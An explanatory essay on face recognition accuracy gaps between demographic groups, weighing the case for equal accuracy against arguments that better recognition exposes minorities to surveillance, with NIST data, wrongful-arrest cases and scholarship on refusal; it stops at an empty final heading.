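# When Better AI for Underserved Groups Exposes Them to Misuse

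## What a performance gap is, and how closing one could expose people

A performance gap is a difference in how well an AI system works for one group of people compared with another. The best-known examples are in face recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 government-sponsored test of systems that rely on older methods. In certain realistic conditions, some of these systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. Speech recognition and translation systems also have performance gaps, as do large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to read, write, translate and summarise. Underserved groups, those for whom the systems work worse, are usually small, poor or underrepresented in data.

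Closing the gap, or debiasing, means making a system work about equally well for all groups. It can spare people wrongful arrests and denied services. But a system that recognises a minority's faces or reads its language well will do so for anyone who controls it, including a government or company that wants to harm that minority. The worry is greater exposure, meaning how easily someone who may do harm can find, identify, read or single out a person or group. Misuse means using a system or dataset to harm the people it describes, whether or not local law allows it. The same people often have reason to fear both bad service and close attention. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists racialised minorities, migrants and many people in the Global South among those disproportionately harmed by AI, and it includes both surveillance and poor system performance among the harms.

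In April 2022, a member of a Canadian House of Commons committee asked whether face recognition in criminal justice would impede charter freedoms. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York, answered that low accuracy threatens miscarriages of justice, and that accuracy that is high for some people and low for others raises concerns about equality. "If it's high for everybody," he said, "there are concerns about privacy." On this account, closing a performance gap replaces a worry about equality with one about privacy. Angelina Wang, a computer scientist then at Princeton, told the same hearing that a system could work equally well across skin tones and still serve racist policing. Neither witness tried to say how large this trade-off is, which depends on which errors become rarer and for whom.

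### Matches, thresholds and errors

Most face recognition systems find a face in an image, turn it into a template (a list of numbers that represents the face) and compare it with one or more stored templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system reports a match when the score reaches a threshold that the developer or operator has chosen.

A false positive is a wrong match, such as an innocent passer-by taken for a wanted person. A false negative is a missed match, such as a person on a list whom the system fails to recognise. As the threshold rises, false positives fall towards zero and false negatives climb towards 100%. In an annex to its study of demographic effects, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested face recognition algorithms since 2000, gives this as the general rule for all the algorithms it tests (NIST, 2019).

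How much an error matters depends on what the system is used for. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a single claimed identity, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database to find out who somebody is. Patrick Grother of NIST has said that a false negative in a one-to-one check "might be merely an inconvenience", since the user can try again, whereas a false positive in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. The inconvenience can be considerable for people whose pay depends on the match. In the opening statements of the Canadian hearing (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #15 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*), the social scientist Elizabeth Anne Watkins described gig workers who had to get out of their cars in dark parking lots and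 crouch in front of the headlights so that an app could scan their faces.

Some face recognition systems compare each passer-by with a watchlist, the set of people the operator wants to find. Longer lists bring more false alarms. If a list has N faces and each comparison has the same small chance f of a false match, a person who is not on the list avoids a false alarm only if all N scores stay below the match threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^N. In one of its tables, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that f is 0.00003 overall, measured between strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. At that rate, a passer-by has a 0.3% chance of setting off a false alarm against a list of 100 people who share those three traits with them, and about a 26% chance against a list of 10,000. For a group whose f is ten times higher, the chances are about 3%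 and 95%. NIST cautions that a significant minority of algorithms do not search this way, and their false alarm rates have to be tested directly.

### Where gaps come from and how developers close them

A single accuracy figure can hide a performance gap between groups, because a test set made up largely of majority-group faces mainly measures how well the system works for that group. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, a 2026 paper on police systems, argues that police forces cannot judge a system by its overall accuracy, because a high false positive rate for one group can expose its members to wrongful suspicion and extra surveillance.

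False negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. The difference arises when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another, which can happen when the training data contain too few faces from the first group. Jenkins compared this with people, whose skill at recognizing faces depends on their "social diet" of faces.

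Languages may follow a similar pattern. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about the Hakka language, proposes that the more unevenly a system's resources cover languages and their varieties, the larger the performance gaps will be, and that poor performance will push speakers towards a dominant language. Both hypotheses still need testing.

The obvious remedy is more data. After the Gender Shades audit of 2018 exposed gaps in commercial face analysis, companies collected extra data on the groups their products had worked poorly for. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) modelled the error for a group as roughly a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group, n is the number from everybody, and the remaining letters are constants. In this model, adding examples from the group or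 from other people reduces the error, but each further example helps less than the one before, and no amount of data removes the error c.

Those diminishing returns affect exposure because even a developer who cares only about average accuracy does best to collect a larger share of its data from a minority than the minority's share of the population. Another majority face adds little. If the constants are the same for every group and each group's accuracy depends mainly on its own data, a group's best share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(1 + p). If p is 1/2, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data.

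Developers can also keep their data and change the training. Rolf and colleagues found that giving each example from a small group more weight can help, though less than a better-composed dataset does. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that balanced data are not enough either. Working face recognition systems use thresholds so strict that only unusually similar strangers cause false matches, and balancing the data can improve a group's average score without dealing with these rare lookalikes. The most robust version of their method finds the ten strangers of the same ethnicity in the batch who look most like a training face, and trains the model to separate them from it. It narrowed the differences between groups while overall accuracy stayed competitive.

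Changing a system's settings is easier than building a new model. An operator can give each group its own threshold or adjust the scores so that they are comparable across groups, but the system often has to know or guess each person's group in use. These changes also close only part of the gap. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight recognisers on synthetic faces from 18 ancestry groups and checked the direction of the bias on real faces. When all groups shared one calibration, the systems overstated the strength of a match for South Asian and African faces and understated it for European faces. Adjusting the scores reduced these differences but did not remove them.

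Finally, a buyer can change vendors. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a think tank's defence of facial recognition, used NIST's data to argue that the best algorithms showed very small differences between groups, some of them too small to detect in one-to-many searches. It also acknowledged that the choice of threshold can change these differences. A police force might therefore close a gap by switching vendors, without collecting any photographs itself.

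### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a face recognition camera stands in a district where a minority lives, and 100,000 people from that minority walk past it. The system's watchlist holds 100 of them, all peaceful activists. The system works badly on the minority's faces at first, but then the vendor closes the gap.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people recognised | 70% | 95% |
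| Activists found | 70 | 95 |
| Activists missed | 30 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| False alarms among the other 99,900 people | about 500 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 12% | about 66% |

The new system is better for nearly everyone in the district. Because it produces fewer false positives, some 450 people whom nobody is looking for avoid being stopped, questioned or arrested. But it also produces fewer false negatives, which is disastrous for 25 activists who are being sought and whom the old system would have missed.

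The fall in false alarms protects bystanders, but it also helps the operator. Before the change, officers who followed up every alarm would have stopped about 570 people to reach 70 activists, and seven in eight stops would not have found an activist. Afterwards, they would stop about 145 people to reach 95. An operator who could not follow up every alarm before may now be able to.

Changing the old system's threshold could not have produced this result. A lower threshold would have found more activists but also flagged more bystanders, while a higher one would have flagged fewer bystanders but missed more activists. Only a better system or better images can improve both figures at once. The figures would be the same if the list held 100 murder suspects instead of activists, but the improvement would then be considered a success.

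### Four routes from a closed gap to harm

Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020) calls the underlying problem the paradox of exposure, in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted or classified are also those it puts in most danger. Klein and D'Ignazio's follow-up, *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), proposes consent as an additional principle for AI research. The paradox is broader than the camera example, which covers only what a finished system can do. Harm can also come from the data collected, the group labels created and the public acceptance gained.

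Collecting data can harm people before any system is running. In 2019, IBM responded to findings of bias by releasing its Diversity in Faces dataset, with a million images taken from the photo site Flickr. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, note that neither the people who uploaded the pictures nor the people in them had agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. They describe a tension between privacy and representation, in which trying to represent a group better can expose it to monitoring and even targeted violence. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) raises a similar objection to gathering extra data only on the disadvantaged group, because this makes accuracy more equal but spreads the burden of surveillance less equally. Datasets are also hard to withdraw once released. Microsoft took its MS-Celeb-1M face dataset offline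 in June 2019, but copies kept circulating.

There is some direct evidence that a place in the training data makes a person easier to find. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, took 1,000 people whose photographs had trained a leading open-source recogniser and 1,000 whose photographs had not, and searched for each among more than a million other faces. The system's first guess was right 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% for the others. The difference was nearly seven percentage points for women and little more than one for men. These were two different sets of people, so something other than training may explain part of it, and the effect is modest in any case. (A model's memorisation of rare records is a separate privacy risk.)

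In the camera example, the improved capability is what exposes people, and it remains after the training data is deleted. Dulhanty and Wong warn that better performance "in any context" can make face recognition more useful for oppressive purposes. They add that African Americans and Hispanics are over-represented in US mugshot databases, which police often search, so any improvement would affect them more. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the same problem with face datasets whose makers present them as inclusive, because the technology lends itself to surveillance that can harm the groups included. These arguments are about what a better system makes possible, and showing that harm followed would take evidence about a particular user.

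To measure a performance gap between groups, developers need to label who belongs to which group. Linghu and colleagues, for example, trained on more than 1.3 million images sorted into four ethnic categories. A developer can use such labels to compare error rates, but could also use them to train a classifier that sorts strangers by ethnicity without knowing their names. The danger extends to ordinary records. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) warns that calls to collect demographic data for fairness may help justify a wider surveillance infrastructure, and that institutions have repeatedly made at-risk communities "hypervisible" in the name of better services. When visibility and safety conflict, it recommends prioritising the affected group's agency.

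When bias is the main public objection to a system, a good result on a bias test can indirectly expose people to the system by removing the obstacle to buying it. Raji and colleagues noted that several legislative proposals, mostly in the United States, would have made audits such as Gender Shades a condition for accrediting face recognition or for a moratorium on it. They cautioned against treating an audit as proof that a system is safe to deploy. Their own results show that a system can have a small gap on a publicly audited task and a large one on another. On gender classification, which earlier audits had examined in public, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but on age estimation it was about 29 points for both. They also argued that some tasks, including gender classification, can harm people even when the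 answer is correct.

### Three questions and four positions

A case against fairness work needs more than evidence that a system became more accurate for a minority and that a state then persecuted that minority. It matters who closed the gap. A police supplier that trains on its own government's identity photographs may close it with no thought of fairness, and Wang told the Canadian committee that models developed in Asia have different biases from North American ones. It also matters whether fairness work contributed something the user demonstrably relied on, such as a dataset, a training method or a favourable audit. The hardest thing to establish is whether the user would have got the capability anyway, from another vendor or a little later. If so, the fairness work changed at most the timing or the price, and withholding it would have protected few people while leaving many with a worse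 service.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want systems to work equally well for everyone, because errors already hurt people and affect some groups more than others. Others favor refusal, a decision by a person or community not to be recorded, studied or represented in a system at all. Advocates of inclusion under a people's own authority want better systems, but only if the people the data describe decide who may collect the data and for what. Others would restrict uses, and think the law should forbid harmful applications, such as searching a crowd for peaceful activists, however accurate the system is.

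## The case for equal accuracy

Supporters of equal accuracy start from failures that researchers have measured. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two photograph collections that developers used to test face analysis. They therefore built a test set balanced by sex and skin type, using photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. The programs were worst at classifying darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

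Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so these results could not show that face recognition had the same gap. In response, Microsoft soon rebalanced its data, and its system became much more accurate on Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. By Raji and colleagues' 2020 audit, Microsoft's gap in guessing sex had almost disappeared.

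The main evidence on recognition itself came from NIST in December 2019. Its researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, which they obtained from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. In one-to-one matching, the algorithms often produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Algorithms developed in the United States had the highest false positive rates for American Indians.

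The same study suggested that developers could avoid the gap. Some algorithms from Asian companies showed no such difference between Asian and white faces, and Grother, the study's main author, took this as an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a police force did not have to choose between equity and accuracy.

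### Where the gap stands in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate of the best systems fell by a factor of three on NIST's one-to-one test with good frontal photographs, and by a factor of five on searches of a large mugshot database. The rate of missed matches now differs fairly little between groups, but the rate of false positives still differs a lot.

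The Federation of American Scientists analyzed NIST's results from March 2025 and found that, among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe. It was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. People who belong to several of these groups fare worst. The top algorithm wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65.

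*Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) reports similar figures for an algorithm from 2023, with about one false match in 16,000 for young Polish men and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The most extreme ratios deserve some caution because they compare small subgroups, whose error rates are noisy, and because cameras and lighting differ between countries. A clerk who files a visa photograph under the wrong name can also create an apparent false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. That is a vendor's estimate, given in conversation, but it is far lower than 23.

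A large ratio between two groups' error rates matters less when errors are rare. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 2% to 1% for men and from 4% to 2% for women. The absolute difference has halved, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. If the rates were one and two in a billion, few people would care. But errors are much more common with surveillance photographs than with passport photographs, and the Federation argues that a high ratio in good conditions may predict an equally high or higher one in bad conditions. Better accuracy can also encourage wider use, so a more accurate system may make more mistakes in total.

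The number of false matches also depends on who is in the database. Grother gives an example in which a database holds 20,000 faces from one group and 80,000 from another. The chance of a false match in a single comparison is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and zero between groups. Searching for someone from the first group who is not in the database yields an average of 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches. For the second group, the average is 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008. After 1,000 such searches for each group, the police would have an average of 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, even though the first group has only a quarter as many faces on file.

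If a developer made the false match rates for two groups equal, the group with more faces on file would still have more false matches. US mugshot collections over-represent African Americans and Hispanics, so a system whose comparisons are equally accurate for every group could still lead to more false accusations against them. Anyone who asks for equal accuracy therefore has to specify whether they mean equal error rates in tests or an equal risk of false accusation in practice.

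Accuracy gaps between groups do not reliably shrink as companies update their software. The Federation followed eight leading companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their false positive gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Since some developers have reduced their gaps, customers can reasonably demand that the rest do the same. The Federation suggests that governments use their purchasing rules to bring companies into public tests, which are still voluntary.

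### What the errors have done

Some people have been jailed after false face matches. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a press release from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 15 known wrongful arrests by US police after false matches as of June 2026. In March, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine, mostly involving Black people. Both figures are minimums, because many people cannot find out that a face match led police to them.

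Police accused Robert Dillon, the man in the press release, of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon is a commercial crabber who lives more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a face recognition search listed him as a possible match for a suspect in grainy footage from the restaurant, and nothing else connected him to the crime. The complaint alleges that the investigating officer treated the result as a near-certain identification, left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the arrest warrant application, and skipped routine checks that would have ruled him out. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, Dillon told the police that he had been hundreds of miles away, but they used the match to discount his alibi. He spent a night in jail,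 and prosecutors or police eventually cleared him.

In 2020, police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault on a security guard after a facial recognition search using a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. Officers steered the guard towards identifying Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

A short detention can also do lasting damage. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a Ms. Williams who had to borrow a phone to reach her family, lost her job because of the arrest and was still trying to recover five years later. Payne (2026) investigated another Florida case in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The man lost $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter.

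Companies have made similar mistakes. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting, mainly in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. Because of false matches, staff followed and confronted customers, sometimes expelled them, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Low-quality photographs on the company's watchlist probably caused many of the errors.

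### The argument from errors to equality

The case for equal accuracy rests partly on the fact that face recognition is already in use. About a tenth of US police departments have it, and immigration officers use it to check people's status. Visitors entering the United States cannot decline it, although citizens can. Someone whose photograph is in a police database has no say in whether an officer searches it. For that person, the alternative to a system that works on faces like theirs is often one that does not, rather than no system at all.

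The errors also affect people who did nothing to cause them, since obeying the law doesn't protect anyone from a false positive. If one group has more false positives than another, its innocent members bear more of the burden of catching criminals without getting more of the benefit.

Most everyday uses of face recognition are services rather than surveillance. An estimated 131 million Americans use it every day to do things like unlock a phone or a banking app. It can also speed up hospital admissions and passport checks, and police in New Delhi have used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. A missed match can lock people out of their own accounts, and a false positive can let somebody else in. The high false positive rates for older West African women therefore weaken their security. Although these services are more common than surveillance, a single search by a hostile government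 can do more harm than years of failed phone unlocking.

Finally, leaving a group out treats it unequally. A bank whose identity check fails for some customers gives them less than other customers for the same fees. It would be odd for the bank to defend this by saying that a poor template of a customer's face is also less useful to the secret police, especially if it had never asked those customers whether they wanted that protection. On this view, anyone who wants to withhold a working service from a minority to protect it should explain why to that minority and probably let it vote on the decision.

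American law supports parts of the argument. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. It noted that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it. A company can therefore face legal action for using such a system on the public without checking its accuracy.

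Courts have also begun to limit what police may do with a match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, went to jail over a fraudulent check although he was not at the bank when somebody presented it. The ruling lets his lawsuit against the detective continue. It would protect people of every group from arrest on a match alone, but it does not require matches to be equally reliable across groups. Police could still investigate members of a group with ten times as many false matches far more often, as long as they found other evidence before making an arrest.

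### Stewart Baker's objection and the replies

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thinks that claims of racist algorithms are out of date. In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, Baker (2022) accepted that face recognition used to work less well for women and minorities. In a 2012 study, the best commercial systems were about 94.5% successful on photographs of men, white people or the middle-aged, but 89.5% successful for women and 88.7% for Black people. Baker attributed most of the gap to too little training data and poor lighting, technical faults that developers and users had since largely fixed. By 2018, NIST was finding error rates below 0.2% in good conditions. At US borders, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019, and travellers' country of citizenship, a rough stand-in for race, had a negligible effect.

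Baker also thought the remaining errors did little harm. Wrongful arrests were very rare, and an officer could prevent them by comparing the photographs and looking for further evidence. A traveller whose face did not match a passport would only have to answer a few questions. Baker pointed out that when a drug works better in men, doctors adjust the dose or warn the patient rather than denounce the drug as sexist. Baker also argued that treating a technical problem as a moral one had driven large American companies out of the market and left it mostly to Chinese and Russian companies.

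Baker is right that systems have improved and that developers can narrow the gaps, as supporters of equal accuracy also believe. But the article's figures mostly cover missed matches. Baker correctly reasons that a group whose faces are hard to recognise will not suffer more false arrests for that reason. Baker does not discuss the large gaps that NIST reported in 2019 and 2025 in false positives, the kind of error behind the arrests. Better lighting would do little to narrow these gaps, since NIST finds them even in excellent photographs.

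Good laboratory results may not carry over to police work. In the Federation's comparison of two NIST tests, the best system for matching mugshots missed about one match in 500 with mugshots, but about one in 30 when matching kiosk photographs with visa photographs. Pictures from surveillance cameras are often much worse. Grother's slides show that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between strangers, so a blurred photograph can lead to a false match as well as a missed one. Nobody has a large collection of such pictures with known identities and demographic labels, so the gap between groups is hard to measure on the images where it probably matters most.

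Careless use adds to the problem. Baker assumed that software reports only high-confidence matches, but in the investigations Grother describes, an officer can set the threshold to zero and receive a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, even if the algorithm works equally well for all groups. One detective got no result from a poor surveillance image and searched instead with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because the suspect looked like him.

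That relies heavily on the officer's own comparison of the faces, which Baker trusts more than the research justifies. The Federation cites studies in which people missed many of the software's errors, since people and software tend to fail on the same difficult faces. People are also worse at recognising faces of other races than their own, and adding their judgement to a good algorithm's can make the result less accurate. Written rules have not solved this. New York police treat a match as a lead that cannot justify an arrest by itself, but they still arrested Trevis Williams after a victim picked him out of a photo lineup. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described.

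It is harder to say how rare wrongful arrests are. The fifteen known cases are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. But Dillon and Osorio could both show that they had been somewhere else, and innocent people without an alibi are less likely to be counted.

These cases support equal accuracy only indirectly, because better policing would have prevented most of them even with the same software. But each case began with a false match, and when a group has more false matches, careless officers have more chances to arrest the wrong person. A police force that buys a more equal system but doesn't change its habits would probably still make wrongful arrests of minorities, though fewer than before.

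### The answer to the exposure objection

Supporters of equal accuracy can accept that a better system may expose a minority to a hostile user, but they deny that this is a reason to leave the system worse. If a police force's camera network makes mistakes about one group, the force will keep using it, and members of that group will continue to be harmed by the mistakes. In the invented example of the activists, the better system spared about 450 passers-by a false alarm. Even if errors keep a few people from being found, those people are not necessarily the ones who need protection, and errors also put others under suspicion. Supporters would rather fix the system and deal with misuse separately, through laws on who may search for whom. This is the usual way to treat a dangerous but useful tool, and it works where courts and legislatures can restrain the user.

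It works less well where they cannot. Findings of bias have sometimes kept face recognition out of a place. Findley recounts in *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology* how the University of California, Los Angeles dropped a plan to use it on campus after activists ran 400 photographs of staff and students through an algorithm and got 58 false matches with mugshots, mostly for people of colour. Fixing the errors would have removed that objection, though the students might still have wanted to keep the cameras out.

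The deeper weakness in the case for equal accuracy is its assumption that the police have good reason to look for the people on the list. The Federation treats face recognition as a problem with an objectively correct answer, namely whether two images show the same person, and leaves mass surveillance outside the scope of its report. That is a sensible way to study errors, and equal accuracy is a remedy for the kind of error that harmed Dillon and Gatlin, who were mistaken for other men. But it does not protect people whom the police identify correctly and had no good reason to look for.

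When a government lists people for their religion or politics, a correct match harms them, though NIST's tests necessarily count it as a success. The Federation itself notes that the Chinese government has used face recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. If the police want a Uyghur for praying, a system that works equally well on Uyghur faces removes a chance of escape. Someone who defends equal accuracy in that case has to argue that the benefit to innocent passers-by outweighs the harm to the people the system helps to catch, or accept that the demand for equal accuracy applies only where the searches are just.

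## The case for refusing to be included

People who have more to fear from a correct match than from a wrong one have little reason to want a system that works better on their faces. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) argued that Black Americans are in this position with the police. Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn who wants to abolish police and prisons, agreed with supporters of equal accuracy that face recognition software often failed to detect Black faces because programmers had trained it on unrepresentative data. Hassein sympathised with Joy Buolamwini, later the co-author of Gender Shades, who had to wear a white mask for the software in her own art project to detect her. Hassein supported removing such biases in the abstract, but asked who would benefit in practice from machines that reliably identify Black people.

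Hassein's answer depended on who used face recognition on a large scale. Half of American adults were already in a police face recognition database, often through their driving licence photographs. Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein thought the police would never use it to hold themselves to account, and that the people who controlled it would mostly be oppressors for the foreseeable future. Hassein concluded that Black people had no reason to help develop it, and might gain "some temporary advantages" from being hard to recognise.

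Hassein also wanted people to resist actively. Technologists could develop ways to fool recognition software or hand out glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras, and campaigners could demand a ban on police use of the technology because it is unreliable. But that argument loses its basis as the software improves, so anyone who also objects to accurate systems needs a different one. Beyond resistance, Hassein wanted oppressed communities to take over existing tools and build new ones for their own benefit.

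Zoé Samudzi made the case for refusal in a 2019 Daily Beast article, *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi argued that better software would not reduce wrongful arrests, because American police regularly arrest Black people for "fitting the description" and the prison system exists less to catch the right people than to maintain a huge pool of labour. The claim about labour is contestable, and Samudzi offers no evidence for it, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the police treat Black people as interchangeable, they can make wrongful arrests with any software.

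Samudzi's most telling example comes from photography. In the 1950s Kodak, which had a near-monopoly on colour film, calibrated skin tones using a picture of a white employee, and dark skin often came out distorted or featureless. South Africa's apartheid government later photographed Black people for passbooks, the documents it used to track and control their movements. The Polaroid ID-2 camera it used had a flash boosted by 42% to make up for the extra light that darker skin absorbs, so closing the performance gap benefited an oppressive state.

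Polaroid's motive is uncertain. The photographer Adam Broomberg believes the company designed the camera for this kind of surveillance, but it may also have hoped to win over chocolate and furniture makers, who complained that their dark products looked bad on Kodak film. Samudzi doesn't show that bad photographs had previously protected anyone from the passbook system.

Samudzi accepted that automation has great benefits, including for disabled and elderly people, but called helping to make state surveillance more accurate "at best, a pyrrhic victory". Together, the two essays make three independent claims: errors partly shield people from surveillance, accuracy serves an unjust institution, and work on inclusion takes effort away from resistance. A person could therefore doubt that errors hide anyone and still refuse to help the police.

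### Do errors give people cover?

An undetected face or a false negative can hide a person from the police, but a false positive draws their attention to someone they were not looking for.

Hassein was writing about software that could not detect Black faces at all, a failure that could plausibly shield Black people from surveillance. But in the best current systems, the accuracy gaps between groups are mostly in false positives, so a system that works worse for Black people mainly brings them extra suspicion. Samudzi's own examples are also false matches, which don't hide the person whose face was scanned. In trials by London's Metropolitan Police, 98.1% of the system's identifications were wrong, and Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress, six of them from the Congressional Black Caucus, to mugshots of other people.

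The protection people get from a system's errors also shrinks as they pass more cameras. In the invented example of the activists, the old system missed a listed person 30% of the time. If each pass is independent, the chance of being missed on all of n passes is 0.3^n, which is 9% after two passes and about 0.2% after five. False alarms accumulate too. Under the same assumption, a bystander with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each pass has a chance of 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, of setting off at least one in 100 passes. Real passes are not independent, because a poor watchlist photograph can make the system miss the same activist repeatedly, and people who resemble somebody on the list keep setting off false alarms. The calculation therefore exaggerates both effects, but Hassein was right to call the advantages temporary.

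New York police used face recognition to track down Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, in 2020, according to a news report cited in *Black Lives Monitored* (Arnett, 2023). The software's errors did not protect him. We can't tell from one case how many other activists it missed, but it was already good enough to find a Black protest leader while researchers were still documenting its bias.

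The case for refusal therefore has to rest mainly on how the police would use better software, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every error rate. Anyone who thinks, as Hassein does, that policing is racist at its core will object to each improvement because it helps the police. Someone who thinks that most searches are for robbers and murderers, and that the law can prevent other searches, will want the software to work.

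### Refusal in Indigenous scholarship

Refusal had a longer history as a considered position among Indigenous scholars, who had good reason to distrust people collecting information about them. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) described her research among her own people, the Mohawks of Kahnawake in southern Quebec. For about a century, Canada's Indian Act had taken legal Indian status away from women who married non-Indian men, while white women who married Indian men gained it. In the 1980s, Canada put the women back on its national register and let each reserve decide whom to admit to its own list. Kahnawake's elected government drew up a membership code requiring 50% "blood quantum", a measure of ancestry.

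Simpson interviewed a man who had lived in Kahnawake all his life but was not on the list. When she asked about the law that had restored the women's status, he kept answering that no one seemed to know. Everyone did know, and Simpson took his answer to mean that they should leave the subject alone. She dropped it, and she kept the details of his situation and her own from her readers. She asked herself whether she could publish something and still come home, and who would benefit from its publication. Her limits went beyond what her profession's ethics rules required.

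Simpson withheld true information, so her refusal is more like a person avoiding a correct face match than one hoping for an error. Her reason was also political. Colonial governments had used knowledge about Indigenous people to rule them and take their land, and Canada's register had itself cut women off from their communities. *The ruse of consent and the anatomy of 'refusal'* (Simpson, 2017) presented refusal as an alternative to seeking recognition from such a state.

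Kahnawake was divided, however. Simpson writes that everyone seemed to contest and defend the membership code, sometimes at once. The man she interviewed thought his exclusion was unfair and said he would like to know more. Silence may have protected the community from outsiders without helping him much.

In *R-Words*, Tuck and Yang (2014) extended Simpson's idea to social science in general. They argue that researchers invite marginalised people to speak only about their pain, that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be the help a community needs. One of their examples is the Havasupai tribe of the Grand Canyon, who allowed an Arizona State University researcher to take blood samples for a diabetes study. The researcher and her students also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins, and some of the results contradicted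 what the tribe knew about its claims to land. More than two dozen publications drew on the samples before the tribe won a settlement from the university.

A stricter consent form might have prevented that misuse, but Tuck and Yang think individual consent is inadequate even when researchers respect it. They say that DNA and stories also belong to relatives and descendants who never signed anything. Face data raise a similar problem, because a model trained on some members of a group can become better at recognising the rest.

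Tuck and Yang also insist that refusal is more than a "no" because it can shift attention elsewhere. They describe how the artist Ken Gonzales-Day removed the victims and ropes from old photographs of lynchings so that viewers look at the crowd. A face recognition researcher taking the same approach might study the police officers who run the searches instead of collecting more faces of the people they search for.

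But Tuck and Yang warn readers against carrying Indigenous ideas of sovereignty into other contexts, because every refusal depends on its own history. The warning matters for Hassein's argument because Black Americans have no equivalent of Kahnawake's government, which can set limits on its people's behalf even when they disagree about them. No single body could refuse face recognition for all Black Americans.

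### Refusing data, and refusing the terms of inclusion

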